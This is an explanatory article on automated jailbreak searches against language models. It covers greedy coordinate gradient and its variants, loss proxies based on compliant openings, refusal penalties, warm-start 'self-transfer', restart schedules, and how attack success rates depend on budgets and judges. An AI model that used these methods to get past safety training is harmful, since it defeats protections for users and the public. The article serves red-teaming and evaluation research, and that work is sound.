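# Automated search for jailbreaks and the reliability of attack success rates

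## What is an automated jailbreak search, and what does it report?

An automated jailbreak search is a program that looks for inputs that make a language model comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. Developers and outside researchers run such searches as a form of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The usual result is an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests on a list for which the search found an input that worked. The rate depends on how the search ran and on who or what decided that an input had worked, which matters because readers tend to take a low rate as a sign that the model is safe and a high rate as a sign that the attack is strong.

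A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of tokens or more. At each point in a response, the model gives every token a probability of coming next. Software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again.

Learning to predict text does not teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so developers train it to do so afterwards, either on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals or by rewarding it when it refuses. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 129 papers, reports a finding that 3% more such examples made a Llama model (one of Meta's open models) notably safer. A jailbreak is an input that gets past this training. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the task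 as finding any sequence of tokens that makes the model produce a response that a judge rules meets a given harmful goal. People found the first jailbreaks by hand, which is slow.

The methods a search can use depend on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how quickly an output changes as each part of the input changes. With black-box access, the attacker can only send text and read the response. Some interfaces fall between the two because they also return token probabilities, and the public leaderboard that Chao and colleagues maintain lists this as a separate level of access.

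### The search problem

As an optimisation problem, the task has four parts: a candidate, a set of allowed changes, a loss and a stopping rule. The candidate might be an adversarial suffix of twenty tokens, added after a request that stays fixed. The allowed changes might be swapping any one of those tokens for another. The loss is a number that the search is designed to minimise. The stopping rule ends the run when a response passes the judge, the loss falls far enough, or the budget runs out. Lin and colleagues break searches down in much the same way, and the scheme covers very different methods. In some, the candidate is a whole prompt in ordinary English and the allowed change is a rewrite by a second language model.

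A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible suffixes of twenty tokens. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) put the standard gradient-guided attack at 256,000 forward passes (runs of the model over one input) per request. Such a search therefore tests roughly one suffix in 10⁸⁵. It cannot even test every suffix that differs from the current one in a single token, since there are 20 × 31,999, or about 640,000, of them.

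Attacks on image classifiers also search huge spaces, but gradient descent works well there because a pixel's brightness can change very slightly, so the attacker can follow the slope in small steps. Tokens can't be adjusted this way. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a small step away from one list almost always lands on numbers that match no token. The nearest real token may be so far away that the gradient's prediction no longer holds. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) met this obstacle early, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, and used the gradient only as a rough estimate of what each token swap would do.

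Some methods try to keep the small steps by optimising continuous stand-ins for the tokens and converting them back to tokens at the end. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tested two of these, PEZ and GBDA, by trying to make an open chat model, Vicuna-7B, output a given harmful string exactly. Neither method succeeded on any of 100 strings. The methods that did better use the gradient as a rough guide to which token swaps to try, then run the model to see their actual effect.

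### The loss and what it stands in for

Ideally a search would maximise the probability of any harmful answer whatever. Nobody can compute that directly, because the number of possible harmful answers is astronomical. Zou and colleagues used a substitute that later work largely kept. They chose a short compliant opening, the first words of a response that agrees to the request, and measured how unlikely the model was to produce it. If the opening consists of tokens t₁ to t_H, and x is the whole input including the suffix, the loss is the negative log-probability

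L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

A loss of zero would mean that the model is certain to begin this way. For example, if a model nearly always starts with a refusal, the first token of a four-token opening might have a probability of 0.001. If each of the other three has a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it, the loss using natural logarithms is 6.91 + 3 × 0.105, or about 7.22. A suffix that raises the first token's probability to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged reduces the loss to 1.01.

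The example is deliberately lopsided, as real models are. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions, which had no such training, and found that the two differ mostly in the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. When both versions had to start with a refusal, the gap in safety between them narrowed considerably. Much of a model's safety therefore depends on how its response opens, which makes the opening a sensible target. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this dependence on the opening to the way such models write, one token at a time, with each token consistent with those before it.

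A model can begin with the compliant opening and still give a harmless answer. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show a suffix that gave the opening a probability above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, a loss of about 0.5, yet the model completed the response harmlessly. To check how common this is, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, ran 800 attacks on four models and labelled every response by hand. Roughly 90% of the attacks failed. Attacks with a lower loss drew fewer flat refusals but more incomplete or unfaithful answers, and their failure rate stayed above 80%. Success did not rise significantly even when they wrote the opening into the response themselves, which amounts to a loss of zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the response was complete, on topic and realistic. A more lenient judge would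 have counted fewer failures, but the loss was still a poor predictor of success.

The proxy can also be wrong in the other direction, because a model may be likely to comply but in different words from the ones the search targets. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama-3 rarely begins a response with the first word of the customary opening. When they changed the opening to match how the model usually responds, the same search reached lower losses and succeeded more often.

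### From responses to a rate

Each harmful request in a test set is called a behaviour. For each behaviour, the attack runs against the target model within a budget of steps, calls to the target or computing operations. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another language model, scores the response 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of behaviours with at least one success.

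Suppose a test set has five behaviours and the attack may call the target up to 50 times for each. It first succeeds on calls 1, 4, 9 and 30 for four of the behaviours, and never succeeds for the fifth. The attack's ASR is 80%. It would have been 60% with a budget of ten calls, 40% with five, and 20% with one. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) write the rate within B calls to the target as ASR@B, so that the budget is reported with the rate.

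Researchers also define attack success rate in other ways. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has an attack produce a batch of test inputs for a behaviour and measures the share that succeed. If one of ten inputs for a behaviour works, the rate is 10%, whereas counting behaviours with at least one success would give 100%.

*HarmBench* is also one of the two test sets that recur in this field. Its makers wrote its 510 behaviours using the usage policies of four AI companies as a guide. Most attack papers use only the 200 "standard" behaviours, which are plain text requests that need no accompanying document or image. *JailbreakBench* has 100 behaviours in ten categories, and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic so that a model that refuses everything isn't mistaken for a safe one. Because 27% of the *JailbreakBench* behaviours come from *HarmBench* or the competition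 that preceded it, agreement between the two sets is weaker evidence than it looks. Both sets remain in use, and in August 2026 He and colleagues used the 200 standard *HarmBench* behaviours and the 100 from *JailbreakBench*.

Two attack success rates (ASRs) measured on the same test set are not necessarily comparable. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the target model could write could shift the ASR by up to 30% under the word-matching judges used in earlier work, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens.

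### From trigger phrases to agents

The technique predates the chatbots it now attacks. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues searched for trigger phrases, short strings that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they accompany. They tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Adding one word made it label 99.43% of the pairs that did follow as contradictions. *AutoPrompt* (2020) used the same gradient-ranked swaps to elicit knowledge from language models rather than attack them. These tools did poorly against chat models with refusal training, and in June 2023 *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) examined whether the models were robust or the attacks merely weak. Zou and colleagues answered much of this question a month later with greedy coordinate gradient, which differs from *AutoPrompt* mainly in considering swaps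 at every position of the suffix at once. On the exact-string task with Vicuna-7B it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 25% for *AutoPrompt*, and some of its suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the attackers had never seen.

Other searches developed over the same period need no gradients. Genetic algorithms keep a population of prompts and combine and mutate the better ones, while in methods such as PAIR and TAP a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure. AutoDAN-Turbo (2025) adds a store of strategies and chooses among them based on the target's last response. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) evolves simulated conversations and reports success by number of attempts, though its "ASR@4" refers to a harm score of at least 4 out of 5, not success within four attempts. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents write the search algorithm itself, test it under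 a fixed computing budget and revise it, starting from a library of more than 30 earlier methods. Against a model that screens requests for other models, the best agent-written search succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method. The agents made most of their progress by recombining and tuning known parts, and their few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stuck search moving again.

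### Two opposite errors

A tester who attacked that screening model with the best earlier method would have reported a success rate of 47.5%, even though the agents reached 80% on the same model. The first way a rate can go wrong is that it understates the model's weakness because the search missed inputs that work. A failure shows only that this search, with this loss and this budget, did not find a working input. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* proposed testing attacks on problems that brute force has already solved, so that any miss must be due to a weak attack rather than a robust model. A poor choice of loss can lower the rate as much as a poor search procedure. When Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed opening as the search's target with a measure of how harmful the response was, the success rate against a Llama 3 model with a defence known as circuit breakers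 rose from 2% to 50%.

A judge can also make the rate too high by counting a harmless response as a success. An attack that makes many attempts needs only one that the judge accepts, and Beyer and colleagues point out that each further attempt gives the judge another chance to make this mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that model judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, at assessing responses to adversarial attacks.

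Both errors can affect the same reported rate and partly cancel. Suppose that for 70 of 100 behaviours, some suffix of the permitted length would work, but the search finds one for only 40. The judge then wrongly counts 15 of the 60 failures as successes. The reported rate is 55%, although the model is vulnerable on 70% of the behaviours and the search succeeded on 40%.

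## How does a single gradient-guided search work, and why does it stall?

Most later attacks on models with public weights either modify greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) or use it as a baseline. In the original experiments, Zou and colleagues searched for a separate suffix for each behaviour and succeeded on 99 of 100 behaviours against Vicuna-7B, but on only 56 of 100 against Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also ran GCG on 25 behaviours at once to find a single suffix for the same Llama-2 model, and that suffix worked on 84 of 100 other behaviours not used in the search. Unless those 100 behaviours were much easier than the first 100, many of the separate searches on Llama-2 must have missed suffixes that existed.

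A search stalls when it keeps running but its best candidate stops improving before it succeeds. This happens because of how each step works.

### One step of GCG

A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it in the model. To take a gradient with respect to the choice of token, GCG writes the choice as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the model's table of embeddings gives the token's embedding. The loss is then a smooth function of the vector's entries, so GCG can compute its gradient, even though the entries for a real token are always 0 or 1.

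Let e_cur be the embedding of the token now at some position, e_v the embedding of a possible replacement v, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The first-order estimate of what the swap would do is

L(after) − L(before) ≈ g · (e_v − e_cur).

This treats the loss as a straight slope all the way from one token to the other. The term g · e_cur is the same for every replacement at that position, so GCG can rank replacements by g · e_v alone, and these values are the entries of the one-hot gradient. A single backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) gives all of them, for every position at once. The step then runs as follows:

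1. Compute the scores at the current suffix.
2. For each position, shortlist the k tokens with the largest predicted fall in the loss. With k = 256, as in the original experiments, the shortlists hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw a batch of 512 swaps at random, each time picking a position and then a token from its shortlist, with equal chances.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 resulting suffixes and compute the exact loss.
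5. Make the suffix with the lowest loss in the batch the new current suffix.

Zou and colleagues repeated this 500 times. Step 5 compares the candidates only with one another, not with the suffix they came from. If all 512 are worse than the current suffix, the best of them still replaces it and the loss goes up. A tester can keep a separate record of the best suffix so far, but the search continues from the latest one. Accepting a worse suffix sometimes gets the search out of a dead end, but it also means a run can continue without improving or return to suffixes it has already tried. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that about 6% of the suffixes GCG evaluated were repeats from the same run.

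### A weak guide to the best swap

Because tokens lie far apart, the true change in the loss can differ widely from the straight-line estimate. Li and colleagues compared the predicted order of the shortlisted tokens with their true order in 640 samples. The concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation, was 0.044. It rose to 0.285 when they added a penalty for distance from the current token. They also sampled the better-ranked tokens more often and never tested a suffix twice. With all three changes, the search used 32,000 evaluations per behaviour, an eighth of GCG's usual number, and succeeded on 78.1% of behaviours on average across five models.

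The coefficient of 0.044 covers only tokens that had already made the shortlist, so it doesn't show that the gradient is useless. The gradient might separate a few hundred promising tokens from the rest of the vocabulary and still rank those few hundred almost at random. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) found something like this when using GCG to write text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside the model Gemma 2 2B. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal activity that responds to some pattern in the text. Within the shortlist, high-ranked tokens improved the result hardly more often than low-ranked ones, though the biggest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. Among tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, those the gradient favoured improved the result more often. The gradient may help even less on some defended models. *May I have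 your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) found that it gave no significant advantage over unguided greedy search on models trained to ignore instructions hidden in the data they process.

Distance causes a second problem. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the dot product in the estimate, which mixes the direction of a move with its length. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions and the slope at the current token was such that the loss fell by 1 for each unit moved right and did not change with moves up or down. Token P is one unit to the right of the current token, and token Q is two units to the right and five up. The estimate predicts a fall of 1 for P and 2 for Q, so GCG ranks Q first. But Q is 5.4 units away, mostly upward, and a slope measured at the starting point is a poor guide to the loss that far away.

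TAO-Attack addresses this by first shortlisting tokens by direction alone, using the cosine of the angle between the move and the direction of steepest descent (1 for P, 0.37 for Q). It then favours longer moves among the remaining tokens. On Llama-2 this raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of steps from 702 to 620. Every success rate in that comparison is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a test set of about twenty behaviours, in which case the gain is two behaviours.

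Picking better tokens had helped only a little, and a bigger jump, from 65% to 100%, came when Xu and colleagues changed the loss. Their version also penalises the refusals that a model tends to add after a compliant opening, and average steps fell to 261. A further term, applied once the opening appears, penalises whatever harmless continuation the model is currently producing, and it brought the average down to 243. They dropped an older modification of the target opening when they added the refusal penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. Still, the results fit the evidence that a low loss on the opening is a poor predictor of a harmful answer.

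Another way to deal with a noisy gradient is to average it over time. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient g_t with a running average, updated at each step as

g ← μg + (1 − μ)g_t,

where μ sets how much of the past to keep. With μ = 0 this is plain GCG. For single behaviours on Vicuna the success rate was 75.0% without momentum and between 76.0% and 76.6% with moderate amounts of it, while the standard deviation over five runs ranged from 1.2 to 4.8 points. That is no clear gain, and heavy averaging (μ = 0.8) lowered the rate to 72.4%. Momentum has more to offer when one suffix must serve many behaviours, because each behaviour pulls the gradient a different way. There the average rate went from 38.1% to 48.6%, but with standard deviations of about 9 and 15 points. All of these runs lasted only 20 steps, and the judge merely looked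 for refusal words. In a later comparison on Llama-2 with 50 behaviours, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, measured 54% for GCG and 56% with momentum, a difference of one behaviour.

### Swaps that only help together

Even a perfect estimate of every swap would leave GCG with a limitation, since it changes one token per step. Take a suffix of two tokens and a vocabulary of three, A, B and C, with these invented losses:

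| | Second token A | Second token B | Second token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First token A** | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| **First token B** | 2.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| **First token C** | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The search is at AA, with a loss of 2.0. The four possible swaps lead to BA (2.6), CA (2.3), AB (2.4) and AC (2.9), which all have higher losses. AA is therefore a local optimum, a candidate that no single allowed change improves. The best suffix, BB, has a loss of 0.4, but reaching it takes two swaps, and either one alone raises the loss.

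If the batch contains all four swaps, GCG moves to CA, the least bad of them. From CA the best swap leads back to AA, so the search alternates between the two until the budget runs out. Random sampling can break this cycle. Suppose each batch holds only two of the four swaps. Half of all such batches leave out CA, and the search then moves to AB or BA, each one swap from BB. The next batch includes BB half the time, so one run in four reaches BB, the best suffix, in two steps.

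Such a cycle is also easy to miss. TAO-Attack tests for convergence by checking whether the average loss over the last five steps differs by less than 0.0015 from the average over the five before. When the difference is that small, the search switches to penalising a different refusal. A run alternating between AA and CA would give averages of 2.12 and 2.18, so it would never count as converged.

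A suffix of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000 has roughly 195 billion double swaps, too many for any search to test. I-GCG, the method of Jia and colleagues, tests a tiny selection of combinations. It first computes the exact losses of single swaps, as GCG does, and sorts the swaps by loss. It then applies the best few on top of one another, testing the suffix after each addition. A later swap overwrites an earlier one at the same position. In the toy example, the sorted swaps individually produce CA, AB, BA and AC. Stacking them gives CA, CB, BB and BC in turn, and BB is the suffix with a loss of 0.4. Stacking only the best two would have missed it. The extra tests add less than 2% to the time per step, but they cover only combinations of swaps that rank fairly well individually.

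I-GCG makes two further changes. It extends the compliant opening that the loss targets, and it starts each run from a suffix that already worked on an easy behaviour. Jia and colleagues tested the three changes separately on 50 behaviours against Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Change to GCG | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 510 |
| Stacked swaps | 72% | 418 |
| Start from an earlier suffix | 68% | 180 |
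| Extended target opening | 82% | 955 |
| All three | 100% | 55 |

The extended opening raised the success rate most but made the search much slower, so its benefit did not come from faster optimisation. Stacked swaps seem useful on their own, but combining them with the extended opening showed no further gain in success rate. In a separate comparison, I-GCG without the earlier suffix, which uses both, reached 82%, the same as the extended opening alone. The 55-step figure excludes the run of up to 1,000 steps that produced the starting suffix, but this run adds at most 20 steps per behaviour when spread over 50 behaviours.

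Much of the 100% success rate therefore depends on a good starting suffix. Xu and colleagues ran I-GCG and TAO-Attack from the same fixed suffix for up to 1,000 steps. On Llama-2, I-GCG dropped to 68%, while TAO-Attack reached 92%. On the newer Qwen2.5-7B, both reached 100%, but I-GCG took 66 steps on average and TAO-Attack took 21.

I-GCG also did badly when one suffix had to work for many behaviours. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) optimised a suffix on 20 *HarmBench* behaviours and tested it on the standard 200. Over three runs with different random seeds, I-GCG's attack success rate on Llama-2 averaged 29.8%, compared with 43.7% for plain GCG. A method that beats GCG on one behaviour at a time can evidently do worse than GCG when many behaviours share a suffix.

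### When the lowest loss is the wrong choice

In the toy table, CA had the lowest loss of the first moves, but the useful moves were AB and BA. Choosing the candidate with the lowest loss in the batch ignores what each candidate makes possible next. Xiao (2026) argues in *TACS* that this selection rule limits GCG more than the quality of the candidates does. In runs on Llama-3-8B, the loss kept falling after about step 350, but the success rate had largely levelled off by then.

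TACS leaves the batch as it is and changes how the search picks from it. The score of a candidate a is

E(a) = L_now(a) + βL_first(a) − γΔ(a).

Here L_now is the ordinary loss, L_first is the loss on only the earliest tokens of the response, where refusals tend to begin, and β and γ are weights. Δ estimates from the gradients how much further the next step could lower the loss. TACS also computes a simpler set of scores that omits Δ. It trains a small classifier to distinguish the candidates favoured by each set, and penalises those that score well only when Δ is included. This is meant to limit the influence of noisy Δ estimates on the search.

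With one suffix optimised on 20 behaviours and tested on 200, TACS succeeded on 96.0% against Llama-3-8B, compared with 20.5% for GCG and 61.5% for GJO, an earlier variant that loosens the target. On Llama-2, the rates were 77.8% for TACS, 30.8% for GCG and 64.0% for GJO. The ablation supports the argument about short-sightedness less strongly than these totals suggest. Without the look-ahead part, TACS still succeeded on 80.5% against Llama-3, so looking ahead accounts for at most about 15 of the 75.5 points gained over GCG, and the rest came from other parts of the method.

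A search for one suffix that works on many behaviours can also be misled by its loss, which is an average over those behaviours. Suppose that three behaviours have losses of 0.6, 0.6 and 3.0, an average of 1.4, and that the first two already succeed. One candidate changes the losses to 0.2, 0.2 and 3.2, which averages 1.2. Another changes them to 0.7, 0.7 and 2.5, which averages 1.3. GCG picks the first, although it only lowers the loss on two behaviours that already work and raises it on the third. In many classification tasks, an example that the model already gets safely right adds almost nothing to the loss. Xiao and colleagues point out that this doesn't hold for jailbreaks, because a behaviour can succeed while the exact target opening is still fairly unlikely, so the search keeps working on the easy behaviours.

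To address this, they choose among suffixes from several short runs using a second loss, which averages only over the behaviours with the highest losses. Zou and colleagues had met the same difficulty in 2023, and scaled each behaviour's gradient to the same length before adding them so that none could dominate. They also started with one behaviour and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than optimising for all of them from the start.

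### How much depends on the seed and the starting point

Because GCG draws its batches at random, two runs from the same suffix can end in different places. Cardoso and colleagues measured this variation when using GCG to find prompts that activate features. They ran it on 50 features, mostly difficult ones, three times from each of two starting prompts, one written by a language model and one made of random tokens. For each start, they recorded the gap between the highest and lowest final activation, as a fraction of the strongest activation found by searching a large body of text. The median gap was 0.20, so a single run could fall well short of another that differed only in its random draws.

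The model-written start led to a better result than the random one in 62% of configurations, where 50% would mean no difference. A good start therefore helps but does not determine the outcome. The researchers chose these two starts because they had the best and worst averages among six starts in an earlier experiment. Neither experiment tested jailbreaks, for which the spread may be larger or smaller. Some features respond to only a single token, which makes them harder to find.

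There is less direct evidence on jailbreaks. Jia and colleagues attacked only one behaviour from several starting suffixes, each a single punctuation mark repeated, and the loss fell at different speeds. Other attack papers usually report the spread of the overall success rate, which can stay steady even if different behaviours fail each time. Xiao and colleagues measured a 43.7% success rate for GCG on Llama-2, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points over three seeds. *TACS*, which shares its first author with that work, reported 30.8% for GCG with the same model, judge, number of steps and batch size. The gap of 13 points is about ten times that standard deviation.

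## When does restarting a search help?

A GCG run that alternates between two suffixes may never improve, while another run on the same behaviour with different random draws may succeed quickly. Restarting gives the tester a new chance of success but loses any progress from the old run. Whether restarting helps depends on how long successful runs take and how many runs never succeed.

### The run-time distribution

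Let X be the number of steps a run takes to succeed on one behaviour, with X infinite if it would never succeed. The run-time distribution is

F(t) = P(X ≤ t),

the probability that a run has succeeded by step t. Each F belongs to one behaviour, one target model and one search procedure, including the way the procedure picks its starting suffix. To estimate it, a tester repeats the search with many random seeds and records when each run succeeds.

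Suppose 40% of runs on some behaviour succeed at step 100 and the rest never succeed. A single run of 1,000 steps then succeeds 40% of the time, and its last 900 steps are wasted. If the tester instead spends the 1,000 steps on ten independent runs of 100 steps, all ten fail with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, so at least one succeeds about 99.4% of the time.

On another behaviour, every run might need exactly 300 steps to succeed. One run of 1,000 steps would then always succeed, while ten runs of 100 steps would always fail because each stops 200 steps too early.

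In general, a tester with a budget of B steps can do either one long run, which succeeds with probability F(B), or B/t runs of t steps each, at least one of which succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − F(t))^(B/t). A run that has failed by step 100 may look the same in both examples, even though the tester should abandon it in one and continue it in the other. The better choice depends on F, which the tester usually doesn't know.

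### When a cutoff shortens the search

If there is no fixed budget, the natural measure is the average number of steps until success. Suppose the tester stops every run at a cutoff of t steps and starts again until one succeeds, and let T be the expected total. The first run costs min(X, t) steps. With probability 1 − F(t) it fails, and the tester is back at the beginning with an expected T steps still to go. So

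T = E[min(X, t)] + (1 − F(t))T, which gives T = E[min(X, t)] / F(t).

For the behaviour where 40% of runs succeed at step 100, restarting after 100 steps gives an expected total of T = 100/0.4 = 250 steps. Without restarts, the expected total is infinite because 60% of runs never finish. Lorenz (2017) calls restarts useful in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* if some cutoff t makes T smaller than E[X], the expected time without restarts. The formula assumes that runs are independent, that starting one takes no time and that the tester can restart as often as necessary.

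Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that when F is known, no schedule of varying cutoffs beats repeating the best fixed one. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) explains why. A failed run has no effect on the next, and a tester who already knows F learns nothing from the failure. The tester is therefore in the same position as at the start, so the same cutoff is still best.

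Restarts help whenever the median run time is less than half the mean, as Lorenz points out. A run with cutoff t takes at most t steps and succeeds with probability F(t), so the average total time T is at most t/F(t). If t is the median, F(t) is one half and T is at most twice the median. For example, if a search has a median of 200 steps and a mean of 1,000, stopping every run at 200 steps brings the average down to 400 or less. Restarts can also help when the median is closer to the mean.

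The simplest case is a memoryless search, where every step has the same probability p of success whatever came before. An example is drawing a completely new random suffix at each step. Without a cutoff, the search takes 1/p steps on average. With a cutoff of t steps, E[min(X, t)] is (1 − (1 − p)^t)/p and F(t) is 1 − (1 − p)^t, so T is 1/p for every t, and restarting neither helps nor hurts.

Restarts hurt a search that makes steady progress. Suppose a run is equally likely to succeed at any point up to step 1,000, so that it takes 500 steps on average. The expected number of remaining steps falls as the run continues, and a restart throws that progress away. If the search restarts after every t steps without success, the expected total is 1,000 − t/2 steps. That is 950 steps for a cutoff of 100, and it falls to 500 only at a cutoff of 1,000, when no run is cut short.

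In a long-tailed search, by contrast, a run that has already lasted a long time will probably last a good deal longer. Formally, Wörz and Lorenz (2021) require that for any fixed y,

P(X > x + y) / P(X > x) → 1 as x grows.

The chance that such a run succeeds at the next step typically falls towards zero. At some point the run needs more time to finish, on average, than a fresh run would, and the tester should abandon it. Wörz and Lorenz proved that restarts help every search of this kind, under technical conditions that ordinary long-tailed distributions meet.

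Wörz and Lorenz also looked for long tails in practice, using programs that search for values that make a logical formula true. Like a suffix search, these programs change a small part of a candidate at a time. For each formula, Wörz and Lorenz made 5,000 randomly modified but equivalent versions and measured how many changes a program needed, on average, to solve each one. For one of the programs, a log-normal distribution, which is long-tailed, acceptably fit the results for 225 of 230 formulas. In the fuller version of the work, *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) preferred a related distribution that approaches the log-normal. The similarity between the two kinds of search makes long tails plausible for jailbreak searches but doesn't establish them.

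Even when run times have a long tail, restarting may help too little to matter. For log-normal run times, the gain depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the run time. Lorenz found that restarts make only a marginal difference when σ is below about 0.8. At σ = 0.7, about two-thirds of runs take between half and twice the median. When σ is this low, a badly chosen cutoff can easily make the search slower than it would be without restarts.

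### Choosing a cutoff without knowing F

A tester can start with a short cutoff and double it after every failure. This works when most runs succeed within a moderate time, but it can fail badly when only a few runs succeed and those succeed early. Ashur and Har-Peled give the example of a search in which one run in 100 succeeds at its first step and the others never succeed. With a cutoff of one step, success takes 100 steps on average. If the tester starts at one step and doubles the cutoff each time, the 20th run alone has a cutoff of more than 500,000 steps, and the chance of success within those 20 runs is only 18%.

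The Luby schedule, from the same 1993 work as the fixed-cutoff result, mixes short and long runs. Its cutoffs are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each block consists of the previous block twice, followed by a cutoff twice as long as any before it. Of the first 15 runs, eight have a cutoff of one step, four of two steps, two of four steps and one of eight steps, so each cutoff takes up eight steps in total. No wrong cutoff uses more than a modest share of the budget. On the search that succeeds at the first step or not at all, the first 100 runs take 280 steps, compared with 100 for someone who knew the right cutoff.

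If the best fixed cutoff takes ℓ steps on average, the Luby schedule takes at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ, whatever F is. No schedule chosen without knowledge of F can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Ashur and Har-Peled show that a simpler rule, which draws each cutoff t at random with probability proportional to 1/t², has much the same guarantee. They also suggest pausing runs that reach their cutoff instead of discarding them, so that the tester can resume one when the schedule next calls for a longer run.

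A logarithmic factor can still add a lot of search, and the unit of the schedule affects how much. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, measured this in a search where a language model writes and revises programs for controlling a steel mill. They had 52 independent runs, counted a run as successful once its program reached a given score, and applied the formula for T to five scores. The best cutoff was between 12 and 24 revisions, depending on the score. In simulations based on these runs, a Luby schedule with a unit of five revisions needed 1.1 to 1.8 times as much search as restarting at the best cutoff. With a unit of one revision, it needed up to 2.8 times as much, because most of the search went into runs too short to make useful progress.

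Reaching the highest score took an average of 76 revisions with the best cutoff, 111 with the Luby schedule at a unit of five, and 140 with a restart every 30 revisions. When Siboni and colleagues ran the Luby schedule, 14 of the 15 runs found their best program after the first attempt, usually between the third and the ninth. The other run produced one of the campaign's better programs at its first working attempt. So most runs needed time to improve, but a fresh start occasionally produced a good program by luck.

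GCG has a similar minimum. Since it changes one token per step, it needs at least 20 steps to replace every token in a 20-token suffix. A Luby schedule with a unit of one step would end most of its runs before the suffix had changed much.

Restarts also help little when single runs rarely get stuck. *OpenJarvis* (2026) describes a search in which a large language model adjusts the configuration of a personal AI system built on a smaller model. The best of five independent runs beat a single run by an average of 1.2 percentage points, less than the usual variation of 1.4 points between seeds. The paper's explanation is that the larger model can change several parts of the configuration in one edit, so a single run can often reach a good configuration directly. GCG lacks this advantage because it changes only one token per step.

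### Cold and warm restarts

The formulas so far describe cold restarts, which begin from scratch and draw again from the same F. A warm restart begins from a suffix that an earlier run found, often for another behaviour, and this changes F. If the suffix nearly works for the new behaviour, the search may take far fewer steps.

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used both kinds with a search simpler than GCG. Their random search needs token probabilities but no gradients. Each iteration replaces a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix and keeps the change only if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with a chosen compliant token. They allowed up to 10,000 iterations and ten restarts per request, though one restart was usually enough.

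This search never accepts a worse suffix, so it can't fall into the cycle between AA and CA that GCG got stuck in in the two-token example. It can also change both tokens at once. If each iteration draws two new tokens from the three available, it has a one-in-nine chance of drawing BB, the best suffix, from any starting point, so restarting doesn't help. With 25 tokens and only a few changing at a time, each iteration keeps most of the previous suffix, and a run can get stuck because of the tokens it keeps.

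Andriushchenko and colleagues use a warm restart they call "self-transfer", in which the suffix found for an easier request becomes the starting point for harder ones. They tested it on 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge and a hand-written prompt around each request. On Llama-2-7B, the prompt alone never worked, random search raised the success rate to 50%, and self-transfer raised it to 100%. On Gemma-7B, self-transfer raised the rate from 84% to 100%, while on Llama-3-8B random search had already reached 100%. Self-transfer also shortened the search to fewer than 200 iterations for most requests, although a few (less than 10%) took 4,000. We can't infer the shape of F for any one request from this spread, since a mixture of easy and hard requests can look long-tailed even if none of them is.

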